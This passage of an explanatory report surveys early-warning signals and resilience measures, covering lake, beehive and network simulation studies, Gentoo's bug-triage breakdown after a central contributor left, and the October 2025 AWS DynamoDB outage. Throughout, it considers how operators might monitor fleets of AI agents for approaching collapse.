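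A high detection rate proves little unless the false-alarm rate is also known, because a monitor that raises the alarm nearly all the time will catch nearly every collapse. One version of EWSNet, a machine-learning model, detected 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the series that had none. When its training data was rescaled, it detected 12% of the transitions and correctly identified 77% of the series without one.

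O'Brien and colleagues chose the data preparation that gave each method its best results on the transitioning series, so careless processing is unlikely to have understated the methods' power. But the samples may have been too far apart to show recovery slowing. If algae recover from a disturbance in about five days, readings 30 days apart have an autocorrelation of exp(−6), or 0.002. If recovery slows to ten days, the autocorrelation rises only to exp(−3), or 0.05, an increase too small to detect in a few dozen readings. The team also applied the signals to every kind of plankton, although theory predicts that only some will slow noticeably. The study is therefore strong evidence against applying the signals to whatever records exist, but weaker evidence against frequent monitoring of a well-chosen variable, as at Peter Lake.

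### Collapses that give no warning

Most of the abrupt changes in the nine lakes were not critical transitions, and theory gives no reason to expect recovery to slow before several other kinds of collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe three of these other kinds.

A sudden shock, such as a huge forest fire or an abrupt increase in fishing, can push a system across a threshold that was not close. The system's resilience has not declined beforehand, so the earlier record contains no warning. A false instruction sent to every agent in a fleet at once would be a shock of this kind.

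A fast change in conditions can also cause collapse. In some systems the valley never disappears, but it moves sideways faster than the ball can follow, so the ball ends up on the wrong side of the crest. The recovery rate never approaches zero, so there is no slowing to detect. In other systems the valley flattens, but so quickly that the system crosses the threshold before a trend shows in the data.

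In a noise-driven jump, several ordinary disturbances happen to push the system in the same direction and carry it over the crest, while the valley and the typical size of the disturbances stay the same. Stronger disturbances make such a jump more likely and also raise the variance. But a weakening pull toward the bottom of the valley raises the variance too, so an observer who sees only the rising variance cannot tell which of the two is causing it.

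### The prosecutor's fallacy

Noise-driven jumps also distort the evidence in favour of early-warning signals, because researchers have often tested the signals on records chosen because they contained a collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this with a Californian criminal case, *People v. Collins*. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the offender's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. A tiny chance that an innocent person matches the description does not imply a tiny chance that a person who matches it is innocent, because several innocent people may match in a city of millions.

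Likewise, a chance collapse may be very unlikely in any one stable system, but a researcher who searches history for collapses will pick out the systems where one happened. To see what such systems' records look like, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population with a threshold below which it dies out. They held all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a bifurcation. In 266 runs, random births and deaths still drove it below the threshold. They measured the trend in each signal with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the signal always rises, −1 if it always falls, and about 0 if it has no trend. Before the chance collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in a random sample of all runs.

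A population usually drifts back after a few bad steps, so one that reaches the threshold must get there quickly, through a run of steps in the same direction. During this run, successive values are similar and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. Someone who studied only the collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that recovery had slowed before the collapse.

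The signals did precede collapse in these populations, and the ecologist John Drake suggested that the pattern could be used to forecast chance jumps. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, responded by simulating the equation dx = −λx dt + σ dW, which has a single valley and no threshold to cross. They selected the runs in which x strayed unusually far, by about 3.6 standard deviations, and found the same rising signals beforehand. The pattern therefore accompanies any large excursion, most of which end with a return to normal. During such an excursion, the system is still pulled strongly back and is unlikely to collapse.

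Boettiger and Hastings's argument applies to case histories of past collapses, including any collection of fleet failures that leaves out the days when the same signals rose and nothing broke. It does not apply in the same way to Peter Lake, because Carpenter's team chose the lake before anything had happened to it and caused the change themselves. To avoid the fallacy, Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many replicates, in which researchers count every outcome.

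Warning signals can be weak even when a system is approaching a saddle-node bifurcation. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection*, Boettiger and Hastings used three records, from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing the threshold, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. With the alarm set to sound for 5% of the stable records, rising variance detected 25% of the approaching collapses for the simulated population, 5% for the water fleas and 5.4% for the ice core. An alarm sounding at random at the same rate would also detect about 5%. Comparing how well the two models fitted the whole record detected 61%, 34% and 100% respectively, but this method assumes that the analyst has chosen the right kind of threshold.

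### Ten beehives and three tests

Honeybee colonies are a harder case than Peter Lake, because the collapse has a natural cause and beekeepers want to prevent it. The mite *Varroa destructor*, together with a virus that deforms the bees' wings, can destroy a colony within one or two years. Counting the bees is slow and disturbs them, but a thermometer in the hive can record continuously. Healthy colonies keep the hive near 35°C in summer, and other researchers had proposed early-warning signals based on hive temperature.

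In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) split the question into three tests, and passing one does not guarantee passing the next. They asked whether a colony can collapse in a way that causes slowing down, whether realistic data are good enough to detect the slowing, and whether detecting it separates colonies that will die from those that will survive.

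**Can a colony tip in this way?** The team first examined a network of influences on a single bee's health, such as nutrition, toxins and parasites. The network contains self-reinforcing loops, so a bee's health could in principle shift suddenly between two states. But a bee's health can't be monitored over time, because any reliable measurement kills the bee.

They then analysed three mathematical models of whole colonies. In the simplest, the queen lays eggs, young bees work in the hive and later become foragers, and foragers die at a daily rate m. A larger colony raises a larger share of the eggs, so a colony that loses bees becomes less able to replace them. With the usual settings, the steady population is about 7,400 bees at m = 0.25 and 3,300 at m = 0.30. Above about m = 0.355, the only steady population is zero.

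The healthy population shrinks to nothing as the threshold approaches, instead of staying high and then dropping suddenly. Mathematicians call this a transcritical bifurcation, and all three models have one. Recovery slows near it, so slow recovery does warn of collapse here. But the number of bees also falls steadily, which is a simpler warning for anyone who can count them.

To test whether realistic data could reveal warning signs, the team added random disturbances to the simplest model and ran it at ten death rates from 0.25 to nearly the threshold. They sampled the simulated colonies at intervals from a tenth of a day to 200 days and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose with the death rate. One year of data showed no lasting statistically significant trend at any sampling interval. In records of up to 10,000 days, significant trends appeared after about 1,600 days, or more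 than four years, if samples were less than 100 days apart. Few beekeepers could wait that long, and the mites can kill a colony much sooner.

The test was easier in one respect than monitoring a real colony, where the death rate may change within weeks and the season changes too. In the test, each death rate had its own record and stayed constant throughout it, so even the one-year test used ten separate years of data.

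The equation for slowing down explains why taking readings more often did not help. A variance estimated from a record of length T has a typical error, as a fraction of the true value, of about

√(2 / (λT)),

however closely spaced the readings are. If a colony takes about 30 days to recover from a small disturbance, a year contains only about 12 recovery times, and the error is about 40%. As the colony slows down, λ falls and the error grows, so the estimate is least precise when it matters most. The length of record that a monitor needs therefore depends on the system's own recovery time. A fleet that recovers in a minute goes through as many recovery times in half a day as such a colony does in about 60 years.

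To test whether the signal distinguishes colonies that collapse from those that survive, the team used measurements from ten real hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were in an apiary where beekeepers treated the colonies against mites, and five were in an untreated apiary four kilometres away. All the treated colonies survived, while four of the five untreated ones collapsed. A probe in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November.

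The team removed the seasonal trend and computed each signal at each date using only the data available by then, as a real monitor would have to. They evaluated the signals by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect signal has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

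| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Daily minimum temperature | Not tested | 0.48 |
| Shift from fast to slow fluctuations | Not tested | 0.50 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the survivors, and they predicted collapse little or no better than chance. A fall in mean temperature did slightly better, which fits the models, in which the colony shrinks steadily towards the threshold. The daily minimum temperature, which an earlier study had found promising, did not help predict collapse here.

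The sample is too small to rank the signals. Four collapsed hives and six survivors make only 24 pairs to compare. If each hive counts once, the AUC of a signal with no predictive value would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.2 by chance, and every score in the table lies within that range. We therefore cannot conclude from these hives that mean temperature predicts collapse better than variance, or even better than guessing. None of the signals came close to separating the two groups cleanly. Proverbio and colleagues treat the scores as descriptive. The simulations, which do not depend on the ten hives, are stronger evidence that slowing down would be hard to use as a warning.

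The team set the alarm's threshold for mean temperature to best balance missed collapses against false alarms in these same hives. Using daily averages, the alarm sounded for all five treated colonies, which survived, and missed two of the four that collapsed. With readings every 20 minutes, it sounded for all ten, so it could not show a beekeeper which hives to treat. The team point out that some warnings came several weeks before the sharp autumn change in hive temperature, and that even an imperfect alarm could help a beekeeper if it came a month early.

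Several things may have hidden the signal. One is that hive temperature was a poor proxy for the number of bees. In some hives the temperature stayed steady from August to October while the colony shrank, presumably because the remaining bees kept heating the nest. In others it fell in late autumn while the colony stayed the same size or grew.

The temperature was also already strongly autocorrelated because its disturbances lasted a long time, so autocorrelation had less room to rise. Some of the jumps in variance and autocorrelation coincided with people handling the sensors. Finally, the untreated hives had more mites, stood in a different place and mostly collapsed, so even a signal that separated the groups well might have reflected mites rather than an approaching threshold.

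### Measuring recovery more directly

Some of these difficulties come from inferring the recovery rate from random fluctuations. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend causing a small disturbance and timing the return instead, because the result then depends less on the strength of background disturbances. This is difficult in a lake but could be easy in a fleet. An operator could pause one agent, or add a known batch of tasks, and time how long the queue takes to return to normal. Repeating the test under the same workload would show whether recovery was slowing. The test would still measure only the recovery rate, so it would not warn of a shock or a noise-driven jump.

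Another improvement is to check whether the rise in variance is accelerating. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, variance grows in proportion to one over the square root of the remaining distance, so it should rise faster and faster as the system approaches the threshold. A steady increase in background noise also raises variance, and can produce a Kendall's τ close to 1 with no threshold ahead. Masuda therefore fits both a straight line and an accelerating curve to the variance, and raises an alarm only if the curve fits clearly better three times in a row. In 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states, the method detected the approaching threshold every time. Its estimates of the threshold's location were less accurate, and those made at the earliest alarms were much too close.

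In a system with many parts, a third option is to compare the parts at one moment instead of following one of them for a long time. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, tested this on simulated networks, including models of epidemics and of species that depend on one another. The usual measures were unreliable because the parts differ even when the network is healthy. In some cases, weakening the links between the parts brought the network closer to collapse but made the parts more alike, so the spread between them fell when it should have risen.

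Subtracting each part's own normal value before measuring the spread largely solved this problem. The team tested ten combinations of model and method of pushing it towards its threshold, each on 40 networks. In eight of the ten, the corrected spread clearly accelerated as it rose in at least 85% of the networks, and in the worst case it did so in 60%. The corrected spread still worked well when up to 80% of the parts were unobserved.

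This method suits a fleet better than a single hive thermometer does, because a fleet has many agents with different jobs and an operator can record a normal range for each. But the evidence comes entirely from simulations in which each part follows a simple equation, and nobody knows whether agents built on language models also slow down as they approach a collapse. The method also needs normal values recorded far from the threshold. Bandara and colleagues could choose such a period because they had built the models and knew where each run began. The operator of a new fleet does not know how close it is to a threshold on the first day, so a baseline recorded then may come from a fleet that is already near collapse.

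## The Gentoo bug-fixing team: resilience computed from robustness and adaptivity

The grassland measures and the corrected spread of Bandara and colleagues both depend on knowing a system's normal state. In *Struggling with change*, Schweitzer, Zingg and Casiraghi (2022) argue that some systems have no normal state. They study collectives, groups of people who pursue a shared goal while members come and go. They calculate resilience at each moment from robustness and adaptivity, instead of timing the return to a baseline. Their test case is the community that handles bug reports for Gentoo, a free operating system based on Linux.

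### Resilience without a normal state

A volunteer team's resilience is harder to measure than a bridge's. Engineers design a bridge to carry a certain number of cars an hour, so anyone can measure earthquake damage against that number and see when traffic has recovered. A volunteer team has no such number, and it has to reorganise itself rather than wait for other people to repair it. Its members, workload and working relationships can all change within weeks, so last year's output is a poor guide to what is normal today. Setbacks of all sizes happen continually, often before the team has dealt with the previous one. An observer therefore can't cleanly separate a shock from everyday fluctuation, or recovery from ordinary change.

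A keynote by Schweitzer (2026), *Resilience: Understand Breakdown, Foster Recovery, and Choose the Right Perspective*, describes what resilience could mean for such a system. A steady system is resilient if it returns to a fixed point after a shock, like the ball rolling back to the bottom of its valley. A volatile system may instead have a limit cycle, a closed loop along which its performance, stability and adaptivity keep changing, and it is resilient if it returns to that loop.

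In judging whether a system has a reference state, the distinction between steady and volatile systems is more useful than the one between ecosystems and social systems. Schweitzer and colleagues say that social systems lack a reference state, while ecosystems often persist in a steady state for a long time. But Holling's budworm forest went through repeated outbreaks and collapses for more than two centuries. A fleet of agents that does the same work every day with the same models has a normal state, but one whose operators change the models, tools and tasks every week may not.

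### The formula and its four corners

Schweitzer and colleagues describe a collective by two numbers. Robustness, R, is the strength of its structure, meaning its network of working relationships. Adaptivity, A, is its ability to reach other arrangements, which depends on the options it has. They define resilience as

R(A_max − A) + A(R_max − R),

where A_max and R_max are the highest possible values. With both maxima set to 1, the four corners of the scale give these scores:

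| Robustness | Adaptivity | Calculation | Resilience | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.82 | A good structure that will probably last |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.82 | A poor structure that is easy to leave |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 | A good structure that is easy to lose |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.18 | A poor structure with no way out |

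The formula expands to R + A − 2RA, so each unit of extra adaptivity changes the score by 1 − 2R. More adaptivity therefore raises the score when R is below 0.5, lowers it when R is above 0.5, and makes no difference when R is 0.5. The formula is symmetrical, so more robustness also lowers the score when A is above 0.5.

Schweitzer and colleagues chose the formula because it matches their verbal judgement of the four corners, and did not derive it from data on which teams survive. Other formulas match the same judgement. The absolute difference between R and A, for instance, gives 0.8 for the first two rows and 0 for the others. But the two formulas can give different results. For example, if a team scores 0.5 on both R and A, the published formula gives 0.5 and the absolute difference gives 0.

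The formula also conflicts with the paper's own text at the extremes. It gives a perfect score of 1 to a collective with full robustness and no adaptivity, although the paper states that collectives that cannot adapt are not resilient. *Modeling social resilience* (Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the framework, calls resilience a compromise between the two qualities. But under the formula, a team halfway up both scales scores only 0.5, and the highest scores go to teams with all of one quality and none of the other.

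### The rise and exit of Alice

Gentoo's contributors use an online bug tracker called Bugzilla. Before anyone can fix a reported bug, someone has to check whether the report repeats an earlier one, ask for missing details and assign the bug to a suitable developer. In *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor*, Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues (2013) analysed ten years of Bugzilla records and interviewed three long-term contributors, whom they call Alice, Bob and Chris.

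As the community grew, more people helped assign reports, and by October 2004 about 170 did so in a typical month. Alice then gradually took over. She told the researchers that she had been practically the only person sorting reports, which took her about four hours a day. The network's centralisation rose from about 0.3 in late 2004 to 0.7 in March 2008, on a scale where 0 means that everyone is equally close to everyone else and 1 means that all contact runs through one person.

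The other contributors also became less connected to one another. Zanetti and colleagues removed Alice from each month's records and measured the share of the remaining people who still belonged to one connected network. That share fell from about 75% to about 30% over two years.

In early 2007, about a year before Alice left, the project suspended her for a couple of weeks after a verbal conflict with another contributor, and response times briefly jumped. This revealed the danger of losing her, but the community did not reorganise. Alice made her last contribution on 29 March 2008, which *The Role of Emotions in Contributors Activity* (Garcia, Zanetti and Schweitzer, 2013) also uses as the end of her period. She blamed her departure on a loss of motivation caused by a disruptive social environment, and was also unhappy with the growing bureaucracy.

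Bob then started a project called Bug Wranglers, which set formal procedures and recruited more people to sort reports. Even so, reports typically took more than ten times longer to answer and to resolve than under Alice. New reports also arrived faster than the community resolved them, so the backlog grew.

The network recovered much better than the deletion test would suggest. The share of contributors in the main network dipped slightly after Alice left, began to rise around the end of 2008, and reached 95% by the end of 2011. The contributors made new connections. The deletion test assumes that nobody does, so it measures robustness but not adaptivity. The speed of the work did not recover, however, so someone who monitored only the network would have wrongly concluded that the recovery was complete. The opposite happened on the Konza Prairie, where output recovered fully but the mix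 of species did not.

### Turning the records into two numbers

To apply their formula, Schweitzer and colleagues used part of the same data, 45,086 task assignments among 8,591 developers from January 2003 to October 2008. They divided these assignments into 30-day windows and drew a network for each window, with a link wherever one person assigned a task to another.

Robustness is one minus the centralisation of this network. The standard formula for centralisation compares everyone's number of contacts, d, with the largest number in the network:

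centralisation = Σ(d_max − d) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where n is the number of people. In a team of ten where one person works with the other nine and they never work with one another, the sum is 9 × 8 = 72 and so is the denominator. Centralisation is 1 and robustness is 0. If everyone has the same number of contacts, centralisation is 0 and robustness is 1. That makes sense for detecting dependence on one person, but it misses other weaknesses. Ten people linked in a ring, each with two contacts, get a perfect score, as do ten people who all work with one another. Removing two people can cut the ring in half, while the fully linked team stays connected whoever leaves.

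Adaptivity is measured as the change in the number of people assigning tasks over the previous six months. The paper's definition of adaptivity is the ability to reach different states, whether or not the collective uses it, but the Gentoo measure records change that has already happened. A team that grows from 100 to 150 assigners in six months scores higher than one that stays at 500, though the larger team probably has more people who could step in. The measure also relies on a moving baseline, the number of assigners six months earlier, so it is not entirely free of a reference state.

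Robustness and adaptivity then have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the choice of formula can reverse a conclusion. For example, x/(1 + x) and 1 − exp(−x) both map positive numbers to values between 0 and 1 and preserve their order. The first converts a raw robustness of 0.8 to 0.44, and the second converts it to 0.55. Raising adaptivity would therefore increase the same team's resilience score under the first formula and reduce it under the second. An operator could act on the sign of the effect only if the midpoint of the scale, where the sign changes, had some independent meaning, such as the level of robustness above which teams tend to survive a departure.

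### The life cycle

In the smoothed data, robustness rose first and adaptivity followed. After 2004, robustness fell as Alice took over, while adaptivity kept rising for a time before it fell too. Schweitzer and colleagues interpret this as the team passing through two resilient states. At first, contributors shared the work evenly but had no good way to bring in newcomers. Later, Alice could quickly find work for new people, but everything depended on her. When adaptivity also declined, both robustness and adaptivity were low, and the team's resilience collapsed.

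Schweitzer and colleagues credit the rise in adaptivity to Alice involving more people, but the earlier study by Zanetti and colleagues found that the number of people assigning reports fell during Alice's period. The rise in adaptivity could have briefly overlapped with this decline, because a six-month comparison made in early 2005 could still reflect the growth of 2004. However, Schweitzer and colleagues describe the wider involvement as more developers receiving tasks, while their measure counts only the people who assign them.

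They explain the cycle with two linked equations, written in the logarithms r = ln R and a = ln A:

dr/dt = α_r(1 − q) + γ₀r − γ₂r³ − β_a·a

da/dt = α_a·q − γ_a·a + β_r·r

The collective divides a fixed amount of effort, with a share q going into maintaining adaptivity and the rest into maintaining robustness. This gives the first term of each equation. The term β_r·r represents robustness supporting adaptivity, because people need working relationships before they can rearrange them. The term −β_a·a represents adaptivity reducing robustness, because too much change disrupts those relationships. Adaptivity also fades by itself at the rate γ_a. The expression γ₀r − γ₂r³ pushes r away from zero when r is close to zero and back toward zero when r is far from it.

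With suitable constants, these terms make robustness and adaptivity cycle endlessly. If adaptivity stayed fixed at a middling value, robustness would have two stable levels, one high and one low. At the high level, robustness makes adaptivity grow, and the growing adaptivity makes that level less stable until it disappears. Robustness then drops to the low level, where it can no longer support adaptivity. As adaptivity declines, the low level disappears too, and robustness climbs back up.

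The model produces one of two loops, depending on its constants. In the first, robustness stays high while adaptivity rises. The formula gives a low resilience score when both are high, and the collective then fails. In the second, robustness falls as adaptivity rises, so the collective passes through a second resilient state before it fails. Gentoo resembles the second. Schweitzer and colleagues call resilience within one loop short-term, and say a collective has long-term resilience only if it survives a collapse and starts another loop.

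The model coherently explains how a team could cause its own breakdown without an outside shock, but its fit to Gentoo is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The researchers fitted eight adjustable constants to two smoothed curves from a single project. The equations have the same form as the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of nerve-cell firing, and equations of this form produce cycles whatever their variables represent. The data also end seven months after Alice left, so they cover one loop and cannot show whether a second followed. A stronger test would fit the constants to one project and use them to predict when a breakdown occurs in another.

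Schweitzer and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating robustness and adaptivity as independent, and their own equations make each depend on the other. Yet Schweitzer's keynote calls them "two independent dimensions". That description fits the equations if "independent" means only that neither can be reduced to the other, but not if it means that one can change without affecting the other. In the Gentoo data the two rose together at first and later moved in opposite directions, so neither could have substituted for the other over the whole period.

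### Too much adaptivity or too little

A year before their life-cycle paper, Casiraghi, Zingg and Schweitzer (2021) attributed the same breakdown to a lack of adaptivity. In *The downside of heterogeneity*, they argued that Gentoo suffered from lock-in. People had learned to send tasks to Alice, the habit reinforced itself, and the community could no longer change it. Recovery became possible only once she had left and most of the established relationships had broken down.

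They support this with a simulation of 100 agents, simple workers that share tasks. Each agent can hold a limited number of unfinished tasks, 50 on average, and fails if it gets more. Agents pass some of their tasks to others, preferring those with a high capacity and those they have chosen before. When all agents had the same capacity, the work stayed evenly spread. When capacities differed widely, tasks piled up on the agents with the highest capacity until they failed, and their tasks then overloaded others.

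When agents differed greatly in capacity, either a few failed or nearly all did, and losses between 50% and 85% almost never occurred. The average over many runs would therefore be an outcome that hardly ever happens. In some runs, though, the survivors shared the work better after the strongest agents failed than before.

The agents had ample capacity for the total workload, but failed because they kept sending tasks to the same few members. Each active agent received one new task every 10 time steps and completed 1% of its tasks per step, so these flows would balance when it held 10 tasks, a fifth of the average capacity. A fleet could develop the same problem if its agents, or the program that distributes their tasks, learned to favour whichever agent had done best so far. An operator can start a second copy of an overloaded agent, which Gentoo could not do with Alice, but the copy helps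 only if the other agents send it work and it has the same permissions and stored knowledge.

The simulation also qualifies the case for variety. Schweitzer's keynote describes models in which differences between agents stop a cascade, because some agents can withstand the shock and do not pass it on. Response diversity in a grassland has the same benefit. In the task simulation, however, differences between agents cause the cascade. The results are compatible because it helps if agents are vulnerable to different shocks, but it can hurt if they differ in capacity and everyone relies on the strongest.

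The disagreement over whether Gentoo adapted too much or too little comes partly from using "adaptivity" for both the ability to change and the propensity to change, which is how likely the system is to leave its present state, good or bad. *Modeling social resilience* says that, ideally, resilience would increase with both robustness and the ability to change, roughly as R × A. But it holds that nobody can measure the ability separately from the propensity, so it uses the propensity as a stand-in for adaptivity and penalises it when robustness is high.

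This substitution ranks a system that is strong in both R and A below one that is strong in only one of them. A system with R and A both at 0.9 scores 0.81 on the ideal measure, while a system with values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09. On the practical measure, the first system scores 0.18 and the second scores 0.82.

The ideal version is consistent with most other writing on resilience. Walker and colleagues treat adaptability as the capacity to strengthen resilience, and Woods counts the ability to stretch in a crisis as a safeguard against sudden collapse. The ecologist Carl Folke, with Holling, Walker and others, called for "building adaptive capacity" in the title of a 2002 paper. None of them would call a hospital fragile for having both solid routines and a practised plan for abandoning them in an emergency.

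*Modeling social resilience* gives an example of robustness and adaptivity working together. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed much of the internet infrastructure in downtown Manhattan, including an exchange that handled 70% of transatlantic traffic. Global routing returned to normal within hours because the network could redirect traffic and had the spare connections needed to carry the redirected traffic.

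High adaptivity can do harm when people use it unnecessarily. Schweitzer's keynote describes managers who keep revising strategies, hierarchies and responsibilities until they wear away a structure that worked. This danger is plausible, but it comes from frequent change, not from having alternatives. In a fleet, an operator could separately measure how many agents are able to take over a task and how often tasks move between agents. Contrary to the argument for using the propensity as a stand-in, the operator can test the first directly by withdrawing an agent and seeing whether another completes its work. Gentoo unintentionally ran such a test when it suspended Alice.

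### Performance at the expense of resilience

Alice made Gentoo's bug-fixing team both faster and more fragile by reading all the bug reports herself. Bob told Zanetti and colleagues that having a single reader made duplicates much easier to spot, and he thought that more people would have lowered the quality. But this also concentrated the knowledge and contacts that made her quick in one person, and gave the other contributors less reason to work with one another.

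In a keynote, Schweitzer makes the stronger claim that all performance measures increased while robustness declined. The original study supports this for response and resolution times, but the number of bugs resolved per day fell during Alice's period. The number reported also fell, and the two stayed closely matched, so the fall in bugs resolved probably reflects less demand rather than worse work. Zanetti and colleagues also warn that they cannot establish causation, and that some outside factor may have driven both the centralisation and the loss of contact among contributors.

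The keynote reports that this observation led to a large-scale study of the trade-off between productivity and robustness, but gives no results from it. Its other example is the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, which cut safety margins and backup capacity to improve its figures before a planned stock-market listing. Performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Managers told interviewers that such choices were rational for them because their pay depended on performance, not resilience. A fleet operator could face the same incentive, since an idle spare agent costs money every day but is useful only on the rare day when another fails.

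The trade-off between performance and resilience does not always hold, though. In the 46 grassland experiments, plots with more species resisted drought better without a matching loss elsewhere, and the Gentoo team became less centralised after Alice left but was still slow. Whether a performance gain reduces resilience depends on its source. Removing spare capacity or routing everything through one member makes the system less able to cope with a loss, but fixing a faulty tool need not.

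According to the keynote, Gentoo also showed critical slowing down before the breakdown. The life-cycle equations give some reason to expect this, since the high valley vanishes at a saddle-node bifurcation, and recovery should slow beforehand if adaptivity changes gradually enough. But the keynote gives no recovery times. Zanetti and colleagues report only one clear disturbance in Alice's period, her suspension, and a single recovery cannot show a lengthening trend. The response times in their data were shortest in those years, but this isn't evidence against slowing, because they measure how long the team took to answer bug reports, not how long it took to recover from a setback. The claim therefore remains unsupported, and even real slowing might not have revealed when one unhappy volunteer would leave.

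### One project among thousands

Researchers studied Gentoo because its central contributor had left and the event was well documented. Like the collapsed populations in Boettiger and Hastings, Gentoo was chosen for its outcome, so it cannot show how often the same pattern occurs without a breakdown. Larger studies better show what usually happens.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 36,000 open-source projects and found that 89% had lost their whole core team at least once. Most projects depended on a single core developer. Only 27% of the projects abandoned by their core developers attracted a new one, and those that lost their core team early seemed less likely to survive. Gentoo was therefore unusual in being large and having many other contributors when Alice left, so its recovery is a poor guide for small projects.

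The lasting slowdown, by contrast, looks typical. In *Organizational Resilience*, Liao (2025) measured how software development and releases changed after a key member left an open-source organisation. On average, outcomes fell permanently by up to 0.8 standard deviations. The severity of the decline varied markedly between organisations, but the practices recommended in earlier literature did not make them more resilient. Sensible-sounding reasoning is therefore not enough to justify adopting the robustness–adaptivity formula. Researchers could test the formula with data on this scale by computing each project's score in the months before a key member left, then checking whether it predicted the size and length of the decline better than a count of how many people shared the work.

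## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: automation that failed together and stalled in recovery

When Alice left Gentoo, the remaining contributors rebuilt their network by forming new working relationships. Most software can't do this and recovers only in ways its designers provided for. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, is a well-documented case in which those recovery methods failed. It involved conventional automated programs, not agents built on language models, so it is evidence about interacting automation in general.

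According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began in the Northern Virginia region at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when the database service DynamoDB became unreachable. Engineers restored its addresses at 2:25 AM, and customers could connect again by 2:40 AM. But AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM the next day, 20 October, so about four-fifths of the outage came after DynamoDB's repair. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 AM on 21 October. According to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the messaging service Signal stopped working and thousands of websites went down.

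### How the address record became empty

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. The addresses belong to load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests across many servers. Because the set of working load balancers keeps changing, AWS automated the updates to the address records. One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan of which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan to the records. Three Enactors ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that if one stopped, the others could continue.

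AWS gives this sequence of events:

1. The first Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it to DynamoDB's addresses one by one. Unusually long delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
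4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check for newer plans was out of date by then, so it did not prevent this.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every numerical address from the record.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor, including the third, from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

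The redundancy that protected AWS against the loss of one Enactor also made this failure possible, because it allowed one Enactor to overtake another. Going from three Enactors to six means that six must stop before updates cease, rather than three, but it also raises the number of pairs that can interfere with each other from three to 15. More copies therefore protect better against crashes but create more opportunities for harmful interactions, unless the designers rule those out. In this case, repeating the check at the moment of writing could have stopped the old plan.

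Gergely points out that AWS did not explain why the first Enactor was slow or say whether the same race had happened before. If it had happened before without causing harm, engineers could have spotted the danger from a record of old plans overwriting newer ones. They would have had no warning from the Enactors' past reliability if this was the first time.

### Repairs that created new overloads

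The other failures followed from the first, and each had to be repaired separately.

| System | Trouble began | Trouble ended | How engineers ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's addresses | 11:48 PM | 2:25 AM | Restored the records by hand |
| Leases on physical servers | 11:48 PM | 5:28 AM | Throttled new work and restarted the lease manager |
| Network settings for new servers | 6:21 AM | 10:36 AM | Reduced the load |
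| Load-balancer health checks | 5:30 AM | 9:36 AM | Switched off automatic failover |
| Limits on requests for new servers | Set during the recovery | 1:50 PM | Lifted them gradually from 11:23 AM |

The leases belong to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A lease manager tracks the physical machines and must check each one every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 PM, and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

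When DynamoDB returned, the lease manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several remedies without success. At 4:14 AM they limited how much incoming work the system would accept and began restarting selected parts of the lease manager. The restarts cleared the queues, and 74 minutes later every machine had a lease.

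By then, a backlog of network changes had built up, so some new virtual servers started without a working connection. The load balancers' automatic health checks often failed for these servers even when the underlying machines were healthy. The results alternated between failing and passing, so the automation kept removing capacity and putting it back. This overloaded the health-check system, which triggered failovers that took more capacity out of service.

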